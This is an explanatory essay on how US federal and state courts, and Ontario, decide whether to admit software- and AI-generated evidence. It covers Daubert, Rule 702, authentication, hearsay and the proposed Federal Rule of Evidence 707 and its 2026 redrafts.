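# Admitting machine-generated evidence in court, and the reliability testing it requires of AI

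## How courts decide whether to admit evidence from machines

Machine-generated evidence is a conclusion that software produces and that a party offers in court to prove a fact. It can be a DNA match statistic, a face match or a chatbot's answer. Andrea Roth recounts in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that American judges were already dealing with blood tests and a breath tester called the "Drunk-O-Meter" by the 1940s, and with the output of commercial tabulating machines by the 1960s. Courts now routinely admit the results of complex proprietary programs, some of them written specifically for litigation.

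Evidence is machine-generated when the software itself has done the analysis, possibly without any person reaching the same conclusion independently. If a bystander emails a friend that John ran the red light, the email isn't machine-generated evidence, because the claim is the bystander's and the computer only stored and sent it. The jury has to decide whether to believe the bystander.

Suppose police swab the grip of a pistol that several people have handled. The swab holds a mixture of DNA, and a laboratory analyst runs the data through a program. The program reports that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, and gives a likelihood ratio, a number for how strongly the data support that conclusion. Before the prosecutor can show the report to the jury at trial, the judge must decide whether it is what the prosecutor claims it is and whether the method behind it is reliable enough. The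 defence may also argue that the report is hearsay, a second-hand statement that the jury should not hear.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it, and the jury then decides how much to believe it, which lawyers call its weight. The party that offers the evidence, called the proponent, must give the judge enough supporting proof to justify admitting it. Lawyers call that proof the foundation.

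On most questions of admissibility, the party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the necessary fact is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court settled this in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The standard is far lower than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, and the judge may consider material that the jury could never see. Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs these preliminary rulings, does not mention the standard. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the rules recommended publishing an amendment that would add it, according to a report by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

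A judge who admits the DNA report therefore decides only that the proponent has shown enough for the jury to consider it. The judge has not found that the defendant touched the pistol, or even that the program got this answer right. The defence can still challenge the report at trial with its own expert.

### General acceptance and reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted an expert to tell the jury the result of a lie detection test based on blood pressure. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused. It held that a novel scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before a court admits evidence based on it, and that this test had not.

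Some states, including New York, still apply *Frye*, under which the judge defers to specialists. The ruling therefore depends heavily on who counts as a specialist. Forensic biologists may accept the statistical model behind a DNA program without having examined the program's code. Roth argues that courts should treat software engineers as part of the relevant scientific community, and should ask both whether the method is sound and whether the code carries it out correctly.

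The Supreme Court abandoned it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Court read the Federal Rules of Evidence as making the trial judge responsible for screening scientific testimony. The judge must look at the reasoning behind the testimony and decide whether it is valid and whether it fits the facts in dispute. The Court suggested five things to consider:

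- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

General acceptance is still one consideration among several. The Court did not intend the list as a checklist, and a technique can pass even if it does badly on one item.

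*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's screening role from science to all expert testimony, so a proponent cannot avoid scrutiny by describing an expert's method as craft or experience. The witness was an engineer who had inspected a blown-out tire and concluded that a defect had caused the failure. The Court asked whether his approach could support a conclusion about that particular tire, not whether inspecting tires is a sensible method in general. The same question arises for software that performs well overall but has never been tested on a sample like the one in the case.

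Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has contained a version of the *Daubert* test since 2000. A qualified expert may give an opinion if the proponent shows that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

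For the pistol swab, (b) concerns the quality of the DNA data that went into the program, (c) concerns the program and its statistical model, and (d) concerns this particular run, namely the settings the analyst chose and whether the program can handle this kind of sample.

The rule's current wording dates from December 1, 2023. The committee received more than 500 comments on the proposed changes, according to *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. The rule now states explicitly that the proponent must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that all four requirements are met. This was already the law, but many courts, as Furman explains, had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. A judge who doubted that an expert had enough data would admit the testimony anyway. Under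 the amended text, the judge must resolve that doubt before admitting the testimony.

The drafters also changed requirement (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods. Now the expert's opinion must not go beyond what the method can support. In its note, the committee advises forensic experts in particular to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Some scientists had wanted more. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic science for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and use the accompanying note to set out reliability standards for forensic evidence. Capra told him that notes exist to explain changes in a rule's text and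 cannot set wider standards. So Rule 702 contains no technical threshold for DNA software or anything else, and judges have to find one in the evidence before them.

Rule 702 also has a gap for software, because it governs the testimony of expert witnesses. The rule clearly applies if an expert relies on a program. Whether it applies is much less clear when a party offers a printout alone, or calls a witness who, in Furman's example of face recognition, merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee is trying to close that gap with proposed Rule 707, which was still a draft in May 2026.

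### Measuring error

Under *Daubert*, courts consider a method's rate of error. Errors can be false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a reported match where there is none, as when a program places a person's DNA in a mixture to which that person did not contribute. A false negative is a missed match, as when the program fails to detect a true contributor. A validation study measures how often each error occurs by running the tool, under stated conditions, on cases whose true answer the testers already know. For DNA software, laboratory staff mix samples from known donors and check the program's results against the true contributors.

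Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 comparisons with people who did not contribute to the test mixtures, and the program wrongly reports 3 matches. Its false positive rate is 0.3%. If it misses 50 matches in another 1,000 comparisons with true contributors, its false negative rate is 5%. A low false positive rate matters more when a prosecutor relies on a match, and a low false negative rate matters more when a defendant relies on the absence of one.

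Neither figure is the chance that a particular reported match is wrong. If police ran the same program against a database of 100,000 people who had never touched the pistol, a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 matches, all false.

Roth writes that judges generally admit software results when validation studies indicate a low error rate and the underlying principles are sound. She sees two weaknesses in this approach. First, the software is often tested under idealized conditions, but laboratories use it for the degraded or complicated samples that human analysts struggle to interpret. Second, error rates count only right and wrong answers, while DNA programs report a number for the strength of a match. A program might rarely include the wrong person and still overstate that number by orders of magnitude. Tests with known donors would not easily reveal this, because nobody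 knows the "true" statistic to compare it with. Better studies could fix the first weakness, but the second is harder to fix because it concerns what validation studies can measure.

### Authentication, the lower hurdle

Authentication is a separate requirement and is usually easy to meet. Under Rule 901, the proponent must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the proponent claims it is. An analyst could normally satisfy the rule by testifying that the printout came from the run on the pistol swab, but that testimony would not show that the number on the printout is correct.

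Rule 901(b)(9) makes accuracy part of authentication by allowing a proponent to authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". According to Roth, drafters devised the provision in 1968 with computerized business records in mind. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed the proponent to make the same showing through a written certification from a qualified person instead of a live witness. The certification establishes only authenticity, so the opponent can still object that the output is unreliable.

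*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (*Texas Law Review*, 2026) searched the two main legal databases for every federal opinion that discussed authentication under that rule between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026, and found nineteen. In only two had the proponent used the rule to authenticate the evidence. In the other seventeen, the judge or the opposing party raised it, and the court still found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in ten of those. Thirteen of the nineteen mentioned a simpler alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item.

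Almost all the disputes concerned data from phones, computers, GPS units and similar devices. One involved artificial intelligence, in the form of software that had allegedly decrypted and organized a set of messages. The sample is small and leans towards contested cases, since judges seldom write opinions about routine printouts they admit without argument. Still, it suggests that federal courts have little experience applying this rule to software that draws conclusions.

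The opinions also differ in how much proof of accuracy the judges demanded. A federal court in Mississippi held that certificates were not enough to authenticate data on a UPS truck's movements, because they did not address the system's accuracy. The Eighth Circuit upheld the use of data from an Apple AirTag that had tracked missing mail, even though the witness who presented it did not know how the device worked internally. An authentication objection may therefore not be enough to get a program's reliability examined.

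Authentication matters far more for a different kind of AI evidence, the fabricated recording that a party passes off as real. Furman treats these "deepfakes" separately from the acknowledged output of a program, which is the subject here. Everyone in the pistol case agrees that software produced the DNA report and disputes only whether it is correct, whereas a dispute over a deepfake is about whether the recorded event happened. The rules committee has drafted a provision on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges reported in a Federal Judicial Center survey that they had dealt with the issue.

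### Hearsay and the credibility of machines

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude it, with many exceptions, largely because the opponent cannot cross-examine the speaker. Most American courts that have considered the question hold that a machine's printout reporting that the defendant's DNA is in a mixture is not hearsay, because the federal definition of a statement covers only a person's assertions.

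In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program rather than a person had made it. Agents had arrested Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border one night in January 2003, and he insisted that they had strayed into Mexico to do it. One agent had recorded the GPS coordinates, and at trial the government showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the court that a tack placed and labelled by hand would have been classic hearsay. No testimony showed how this one was made, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. They concluded from this that the program had generated the original. The opinion cites five other federal appeals courts that had also held machine statements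 not to be hearsay. State courts have not been unanimous. In 2008, Delaware's supreme court excluded MapQuest driving estimates as hearsay.

Kozinski acknowledged that a machine might malfunction or that someone might tamper with it, but he said the rules of authentication address those concerns. If the defendant had objected on authentication grounds, the proponent would have had to establish Google Earth's reliability, but he objected only on hearsay grounds. The court also rejected the defendant's claim under the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, holding that the clause applies only to hearsay.

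Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay. She rejects the idea that the programmer is the real speaker, since someone who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed those events. But she disputes the inference that machine output is therefore like a knife or a bloodstain, which jurors can inspect for themselves. Jurors cannot tell whether a match statistic is sound by looking at it, so they have to trust its source, as they trust a witness. That source can mislead them in ways she calls "black box dangers".

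Some machines are designed to give false information, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during tests. Others produce output that jurors will misread. For example, a diagnostic program may label a cause of death "most likely" without indicating how likely that is. Other machines make analytical errors. A breath tester can count alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from the lungs, and a coding error in one DNA program changed the match statistics in several Australian cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten.

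Roth argues that the test for scrutinizing a machine's credibility should be whether closer scrutiny helps juries reach accurate decisions, regardless of what goes on inside the machine. On this view, it does not matter if credibility is a human quality or that a machine has no intention to deceive. That seems right, but it does not settle how much scrutiny is justified. She accepts that machine evidence has made fact-finding more accurate overall, and she does not want a hearsay-style ban. Such a ban would depend on the oath and cross-examination, which no program can undergo. It would also exclude evidence that came into use largely because human witnesses are fallible.

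Roth would rather give the opponent other ways to challenge the evidence. Before trial, the defence in the pistol case could rerun the program with different inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. It could also obtain the source code if it needed the code to examine the result. At trial, it could show the jury inconsistent outputs from the same program. Roth also argues that accusatory output from proprietary software might make the machine a "witness" under the Confrontation Clause, which conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's position. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she groups software with animals and absent human speakers as sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, and argues that the rules give litigants too few ways to challenge any of them.

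## The federal rules that apply and the proposed Rule 707

Which federal rule governs software output depends on how a party presents it to the jury. An expert may rely on it in forming an opinion, or a lay (non-expert) witness may report it. The party may also offer it as a document with a written certificate, without calling a witness to explain it. The same face match could be presented in any of these ways, but Rule 702 clearly applies only when an expert relies on it.

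### Three routes to the jury

In the pistol case, the prosecutor would normally call the analyst who ran the DNA program to give an opinion about whose DNA was on the grip. The judge would apply Rule 702 to that opinion and to the software behind it. Furman treats this as settled. The prosecutor knows what to prove and has a witness who can try to prove it, and the defence has someone to cross-examine.

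A detective might type the facts of a burglary into ChatGPT, get back a suspect's name, and repeat it on the witness stand. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives a similar example in a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer or a crime victim from telling the jury that ChatGPT picked out the defendant. Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialized knowledge, but the detective could reply that he is only describing what appeared on his screen. Most judges would presumably find some way to exclude a chatbot's guess. A face match is a harder case because the officer reporting it may use the software every day and sound confident, yet not know how often it is wrong.

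When a party offers machine output with a certificate, there may be no witness. Suppose an artist sues for copyright infringement and offers a score from a machine-learning program that measures how similar two works of art are. Furman uses such a score as an example of output whose flaws may be hidden in the program. Under Rule 902(13), an employee of the software company could sign a certificate describing the program and stating that it produces accurate results. The score could then go to the jury as an exhibit. The defendant could still object that the score is unreliable, but Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify, and here nobody does, so it is unclear what standard the judge should use to decide the objection.

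If the artist calls an expert, she must show that the program's methods are reliable, but she may have to show much less if she doesn't. A proponent with a weak tool may therefore do better without an expert. The advisory committee that drafts the federal evidence rules set out to remove that advantage.

### Rule 707 as published in August 2025

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and held two symposia on it. It considered adding a subdivision to Rule 702 but decided not to, because it had just amended that rule and because a passage about machines would fit badly in a rule that covers every kind of expert. Instead, it drafted a new Rule 707 and released it for public comment in August 2025.

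The published text applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a proponent offered without an expert witness and that Rule 702 would cover if a witness testified to it. Such evidence had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

To apply the second condition, a judge would ask whether a person stating the same conclusion would have to qualify as an expert. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool investigators use to extract the contents of phones. If it merely makes a copy, she said, the copy may not need an expert to support it. But if investigators then feed the contents into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships between people, that tool is doing work an expert would normally do. At the meeting, Roth similarly distinguished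 extracting a list of calls from deciding which caller is a key contact.

The proposed rule exempted simple instruments because "machine-generated" is a broad term. Without the exception, a party who wanted to prove the temperature of a room might have had to show that thermometers are reliable. But the word "simple" is hard to apply. A breath tester is familiar and displays a single number, yet alcohol left in the mouth can distort the reading.

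The committee published the proposed rule before deciding whether any rule was necessary. According to Furman, it wanted the comments to help it decide and to refine the text.

### The comments

The committee held public hearings on January 15 and January 29, 2026, and the comment period closed on February 16. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey* that the committee heard "extensive concerns" at the first hearing. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' hearing schedule (2026) listed Roth, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, among the witnesses for the second.

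The committee had received 59 written comments on Rule 707 by the deadline. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it subject to revisions, and 27 opposed it. The minutes do not classify the other two. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) gives a larger total of more than 70, most likely because it covers both proposals then out for comment. The other proposal, to change Rule 609 on the use of past convictions to discredit witnesses, received 15 comments, which brings the combined total to 74. Late letters could also account for some of the difference.

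Some of the 27 opponents thought courts needed no new rule, while others wanted AI evidence screened but expected the proposed text to do it badly.

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, said in May 2026 that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, so the committee was writing a rule for a problem that had not yet arisen. A witness at the January 15 hearing had looked for cases in which a party offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert and had found none, according to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). If that is right, waiting would let the committee base a rule on actual disputes and avoid committing to definitions in a field that changes faster than federal rules do.

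The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens agreed, and said that federal defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases. The two sides may disagree because they rely on different sources. A search of judicial opinions finds only the evidence that somebody challenged and a judge then wrote about. Defence lawyers also see evidence that no opinion mentions, including evidence in cases that never go to trial. The lack of opinions is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem, though the defenders' reports do not show how common the problem is.

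The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. This argument has some merit. If only an expert could reach a conclusion, a judge could treat it as expert testimony whoever presents it, and could refuse to let a party avoid Rule 702 by choosing a less qualified witness. Shapiro said that judges can also already use Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence, to require an expert before admitting AI output.

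But a judge doesn't have to ask for an expert. Rule 611 doesn't set out what a proponent of software output must prove, so two judges could treat the same face match differently without either making an obvious legal error. Roth told the committee that a judge today could admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed the new rule for a similar reason. In a letter of February 4, 2026, it argued that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, and that parties should not be able to use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The supporters have the better argument on this point, because the existing rules allow a careful judge to reach the right result but do not require it.

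The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that favours free enterprise and limited government, praised the aims of Rule 707 but urged the committee to reject it. The foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that the rule would give parties a way to introduce AI evidence without an expert. A lawyer who now hires an expert out of caution might read a rule headed by the words "without an expert" as permission to avoid the expense.

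Roth answered this in a comment letter of February 16, which Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes. "On the contrary," she wrote, "the status quo already allows this." She seems to be right about the law, since the proposed rule would add a requirement where there may now be none. But her answer does not fully address the critics' worry, which is about how lawyers would behave. Lawyers who are unsure whether they need an expert may hire one to be safe, and fewer might do so if the rule removed that uncertainty. How much that matters depends on how strictly judges would apply the four requirements without an expert to explain them.

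Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" in the proposed rule was too broad. Read literally, it could cover faxes and emails, which the committee had never meant to include. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as more precise. Some also objected to the exception for simple instruments, because nobody could say with confidence which instruments were simple.

Some commentators objected to borrowing the requirements of Rule 702. The January 15 witness argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and that the committee could write standards for machines directly. Capra, the committee's reporter, advised against separate standards. Parties will often present AI output through an expert, and Rule 702 would still govern that testimony. If Rule 707 had different standards, the same program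 could pass with an expert and fail without one, or the reverse. A judge might even have to apply both rules to the same evidence. This is a good reason to use the same legal test, but judges would still have to work out what "reliable principles and methods" means for a language model.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin accepts that there is a gap but sees a narrower one. In his view, the American rules mostly work well for AI, because experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, and courts have ways to deter and detect forgeries. He finds the rules lacking when non-expert witnesses testify about AI output. His title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, indicates that he would look to hearsay law for the remedy.

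Treating AI output as hearsay is attractive partly because courts would start by excluding it. If the detective in the burglary case testified that an absent criminologist had named the defendant, the judge would exclude the testimony as hearsay unless an exception applied, without first having to examine the criminologist's methods. If courts treated ChatGPT's answer the same way, a proponent who wanted to use it would have a strong reason to call an expert, and Rule 702 would then apply in the ordinary way. Judges and trial lawyers also deal with hearsay constantly, but many of them seldom assess validation studies.

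But most American courts hold that machine output is not hearsay, so courts or rule-makers would have to change that position, at least for some kinds of software. They would also have to keep the change from reaching GPS coordinates and thermometer readings, which raises much the same problem of definition that arose with Rule 707. Furman gives another reason for doubt: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and no program can undergo it. A hearsay rule could still force the proponent to produce a human expert, but the expert would be answering for the program's reliability, which brings the court back to the questions in Rule 702.

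### The May 2026 redraft, clause by clause

Before the committee met on May 7, 2026, Capra prepared three revised versions of Rule 707. The members preferred Version Two, which has five subdivisions. Furman's report includes its full text and a draft explanatory note.

Subdivision (a) keeps the original idea and applies when a party offers "a product of artificial intelligence" without an expert witness and Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a witness. It now lists the four requirements, so a judge does not have to look them up in Rule 702. The redraft requires the proponent to "establish" each requirement but omits the words "more likely than not" that the committee added to Rule 702 in 2023. The draft note makes clear that the same standard applies, and the committee's proposed amendment to Rule 104(a) would apply it to admissibility rulings generally.

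Under subdivision (b), the proponent must ordinarily meet those requirements by providing an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof that the data were sufficient, the methods reliable and the application sound. This is the most disputed part of the redraft.

Under subdivision (c), the evidence is admissible only if the proponent tells the other side about it early enough to allow a fair chance to respond. The published version had mentioned notice only in its explanatory note, and commentators had asked for more. Roth supports the requirement but wants an exception for good cause, since a party may not know before trial that it will need to call an expert. For example, a defendant might decide to run an analysis only after hearing a prosecution witness testify. The draft text has no such exception,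 although the committee describes the provision as flexible.

Subdivision (d) exempts facts that a court can accept without proof under Rule 201, a procedure called judicial notice. Capra's example was the distance between two places on Google Maps, which courts already judicially notice. This exemption partly replaces the one for simple scientific instruments, which the redraft drops. Shapiro objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect technologies that courts already accept. Roth expected some disagreement before courts settled on which tools qualify. She preferred that uncertainty to admitting analytical output without scrutiny.

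Subdivision (e) uses language from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to define artificial intelligence as machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. This definition excludes emails and faxes more clearly than "machine-generated" did, but its limits are still uncertain. For example, the DNA program in the pistol case computes a likelihood ratio from a statistical model, and a lawyer could argue that this ratio is not a prediction, recommendation or decision. In the draft note, however, the committee describes AI as a process that can "draw inferences from existing data", which fits the program well. A prosecutor who offered the DNA report without an expert could therefore begin by contesting whether Rule 707 applied. The Justice Department raised a related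 concern that many common tools combine AI with other technology. The department also uses a different definition of AI.

According to the draft note, a party that satisfied Rule 707 would automatically satisfy the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9), because reliability is harder to prove than authenticity. However, neither meeting Rule 901(b)(9) nor providing a certificate under Rule 902(13) would be enough to satisfy Rule 707. In the copyright case, the artist could still use a certificate to prove where the similarity score came from, but she would also have to prove that the program was reliable.

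Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The note allows an exception if an expert shows how developers trained the system and points to validation studies with low error rates. For large language models, this exception could easily become the normal route, because even their developers can explain only part of how a given answer came about. The strength of the evidence would then depend mainly on the quality of the testing, and the note lists several things for judges to check, such as whether the tests resembled the case at hand.

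### Whether an expert must lay the foundation

The three versions differ mainly in whether the proponent needs an expert to persuade the judge and whether it also needs one to testify before the jury.

| | To persuade the judge | In front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Version One | Expert required | No expert required |
| Version Two | Expert ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances | No expert required |
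| Version Three | Expert required | Expert required |

Suppose the prosecutor in the pistol case has several independent validation studies of the DNA program but no expert. Version One would exclude the report. Version Two would allow the judge to admit it if the studies were convincing and the circumstances exceptional. Version Three would require the prosecutor to have an expert at the hearing and again at trial, which would make the rule almost the same as Rule 702.

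Some commentators wanted an expert in every case. Software can't report that a sample was unusual or a setting was wrong, so someone who understands the program has to notice. A judge with questions about the sample on this pistol also can't get answers from a validation study written two years earlier. This argument is strongest on the fourth requirement, that the method was reliably applied to the facts of the case. General studies can show that a program works on mixtures of three people's DNA, but not that the analyst was right to assume three contributors here.

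Others thought an absolute requirement was too strict. They argued that if unbiased tests show a system is accurate, an expert who repeats the results adds little. Some expected that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make the rule out of date. In a small civil case, an expert could also cost more than the claim is worth. Version Two requires the proponent to "provide" an expert, which Roth took to mean that a written statement could sometimes be enough, as it already can be in hearings on expert evidence. That reading would reduce the cost.

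Version Two is a compromise, and its effect depends heavily on how judges understand "exceptional circumstances". In the draft note, the committee expects that the requirements "will ordinarily be impossible to meet" without an expert, and it emphasizes that it does not want to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts. These passages suggest that a proponent should rarely plan on doing without an expert. Capra nevertheless told the committee that experts might become less necessary for some AI output as the technology develops. If good validation studies became common, a judge would have to decide whether routinely available proof can still count as exceptional.

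Even under Version One or Two, a jury might see AI output without hearing from an expert. The judge could rule the output admissible after hearing from an expert or reading an expert's statement, and the proponent could then show it to the jury through a technician. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to consider whether an opponent can meaningfully test such evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

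In its draft note, the committee recognizes the difficulty and suggests that the opponent could call its own expert, introduce contrary data, or show that the program has given inconsistent answers. It also recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors and that output should not be assumed reliable because a machine produced it. These measures would help a well-funded opponent more than a poor one. To show that a program gives inconsistent answers, an expert needs access to it, time to run it and someone to pay for the work. Version Three would put more of that burden on the party that chose to rely on the software, but it would also exclude some accurate output that nobody could afford to sponsor.

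### The Boston meeting and the state of the project

The changes since August 2025 were so extensive that the committee agreed it would have to publish the rule again before adopting it. In May it chose to wait and first ask technical experts and practising lawyers about Version Two at its autumn meeting. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises the drafting of all federal court rules, had suggested this. The members voted unanimously to continue the discussion, though they did not all agree that a rule was needed. The Justice Department wanted no Rule 707 but supported taking it up again in the autumn.

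The committee planned to consider deepfakes at the same meeting. Its working draft of Rule 901(c) would require a party that calls an item an AI fabrication to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. In the Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 of the 931 judges who responded reported such challenges. The response rate was 45 percent, and the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed.

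The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect science ever to provide a way to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Their testimony supports the case for a deepfake rule but has little bearing on Rule 707, which concerns output that a party openly presents as machine-generated.

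The prospects for both rules look poor. Bellin's abstract, which appeared on the day of the meeting, says the federal proposal did not survive its comment period. That is true of the published text, but the committee was still studying the redraft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

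Even a revived rule would take years to affect a trial. A federal evidence rule has to go through public comment, two committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has a chance to block it. Furman told the committee in May that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. The committee published neither AI rule that summer, so the earliest date moved to December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away in any form. It added that the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

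For now, a proponent in federal court is safest calling an expert who knows the software and can defend its use on the facts of the case. An opponent who faces a lay witness or a certificate should object to the output's reliability as well as its authenticity. The opponent can ask the judge to apply Rule 702, or to use Rule 611 to require an expert. The opponent can cite the argument for this in the committee's draft note, but the note has no legal force.

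## The rules in US states and other countries

The federal rules bind only federal courts. State courts, which try most American criminal cases, apply their own evidence law, and other countries assign the burden of proof differently. In a US federal court, the prosecutor in the pistol case must show that the DNA program is reliable before the jury sees its report. English courts presume that the computer was working unless the defence points to some reason for doubt.

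### US states

Few states have written rules specifically for AI evidence. In October 2026, Bellin's abstract on Legal Theory Blog described the states as "unable to reach consensus on a solution". Courts therefore decide most disputes under general law on scientific evidence, as New Jersey courts did in their rulings on DNA software.

Louisiana's Act 250 requires attorneys to use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The governor signed the act, a revision of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, on June 11, 2025, and it took effect that August, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). Mondaq's *AI meets the courtroom* (2025) calls the act the first inclusive statewide framework for AI-generated evidence.

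That description is generous, because the duty concerns only authenticity. In the copyright case, the artist's lawyer could probably comply by confirming that the program produced the similarity score and that nobody had altered it, without asking how often the program's scores are wrong. The act may discourage lawyers from offering deepfakes, but it adds little protection against genuine output that is mistaken.

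California has an older rule that resembles the English presumption. Under section 1552 of its Evidence Code, courts presume that a printout accurately represents the information in the computer. If the opponent introduces evidence that the printout is inaccurate or unreliable, the proponent must prove its accuracy by a preponderance of the evidence. But a state appeals court held in *People v. Hawkins* (2002) that the presumption establishes only that the computer's print function worked. It would help show that a printout matches what a DNA program computed, but not that the computation was right. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 11, which would have required the state's Judicial Council to study AI's effect on evidence and write any rules that courts needed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

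A New York bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would require more of the proponent. It separates evidence that AI "created" from evidence that AI "processed" by drawing a conclusion from existing information. For both kinds, the proponent would have to establish that the specific use of AI in the case was reliable and accurate. Created evidence would also need substantial support from independent, admissible evidence.

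Rule 702 does not require such corroboration. Requiring it would reduce the harm from a single wrong output, but only if the supporting evidence were independent. Suppose face recognition software suggests a suspect, and police then show that person's photograph to an eyewitness, who picks it out. The identification is not independent of the software, even though it looks like a second piece of evidence, because the software's suggestion led police to show the witness that photograph.

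### Ontario's draft civil rules

Ontario is drafting rules for acknowledged AI evidence and deepfakes in civil cases. A subcommittee of the province's Civil Rules Committee consulted on four proposals in 2025. Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal, who chairs both bodies, says the subcommittee then produced a "seriously amended set of rules", which has gone to Attorney General Doug Downey. Lauwers gave *Law Times* a summary of the rules in October, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on November 3 that he expected the revised text that month.

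Ontario amended its civil rules in August 2026, but for a different purpose. The amendments require people who sign written arguments or expert reports to certify that their quotations are accurate, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026).

Under the rules Lauwers summarized, a court may require the proponent of acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts. It may also require proof that the system is valid and reliable. Judges would pay particular attention to bias, both from unrepresentative samples and in the form of discrimination of the kind Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits.

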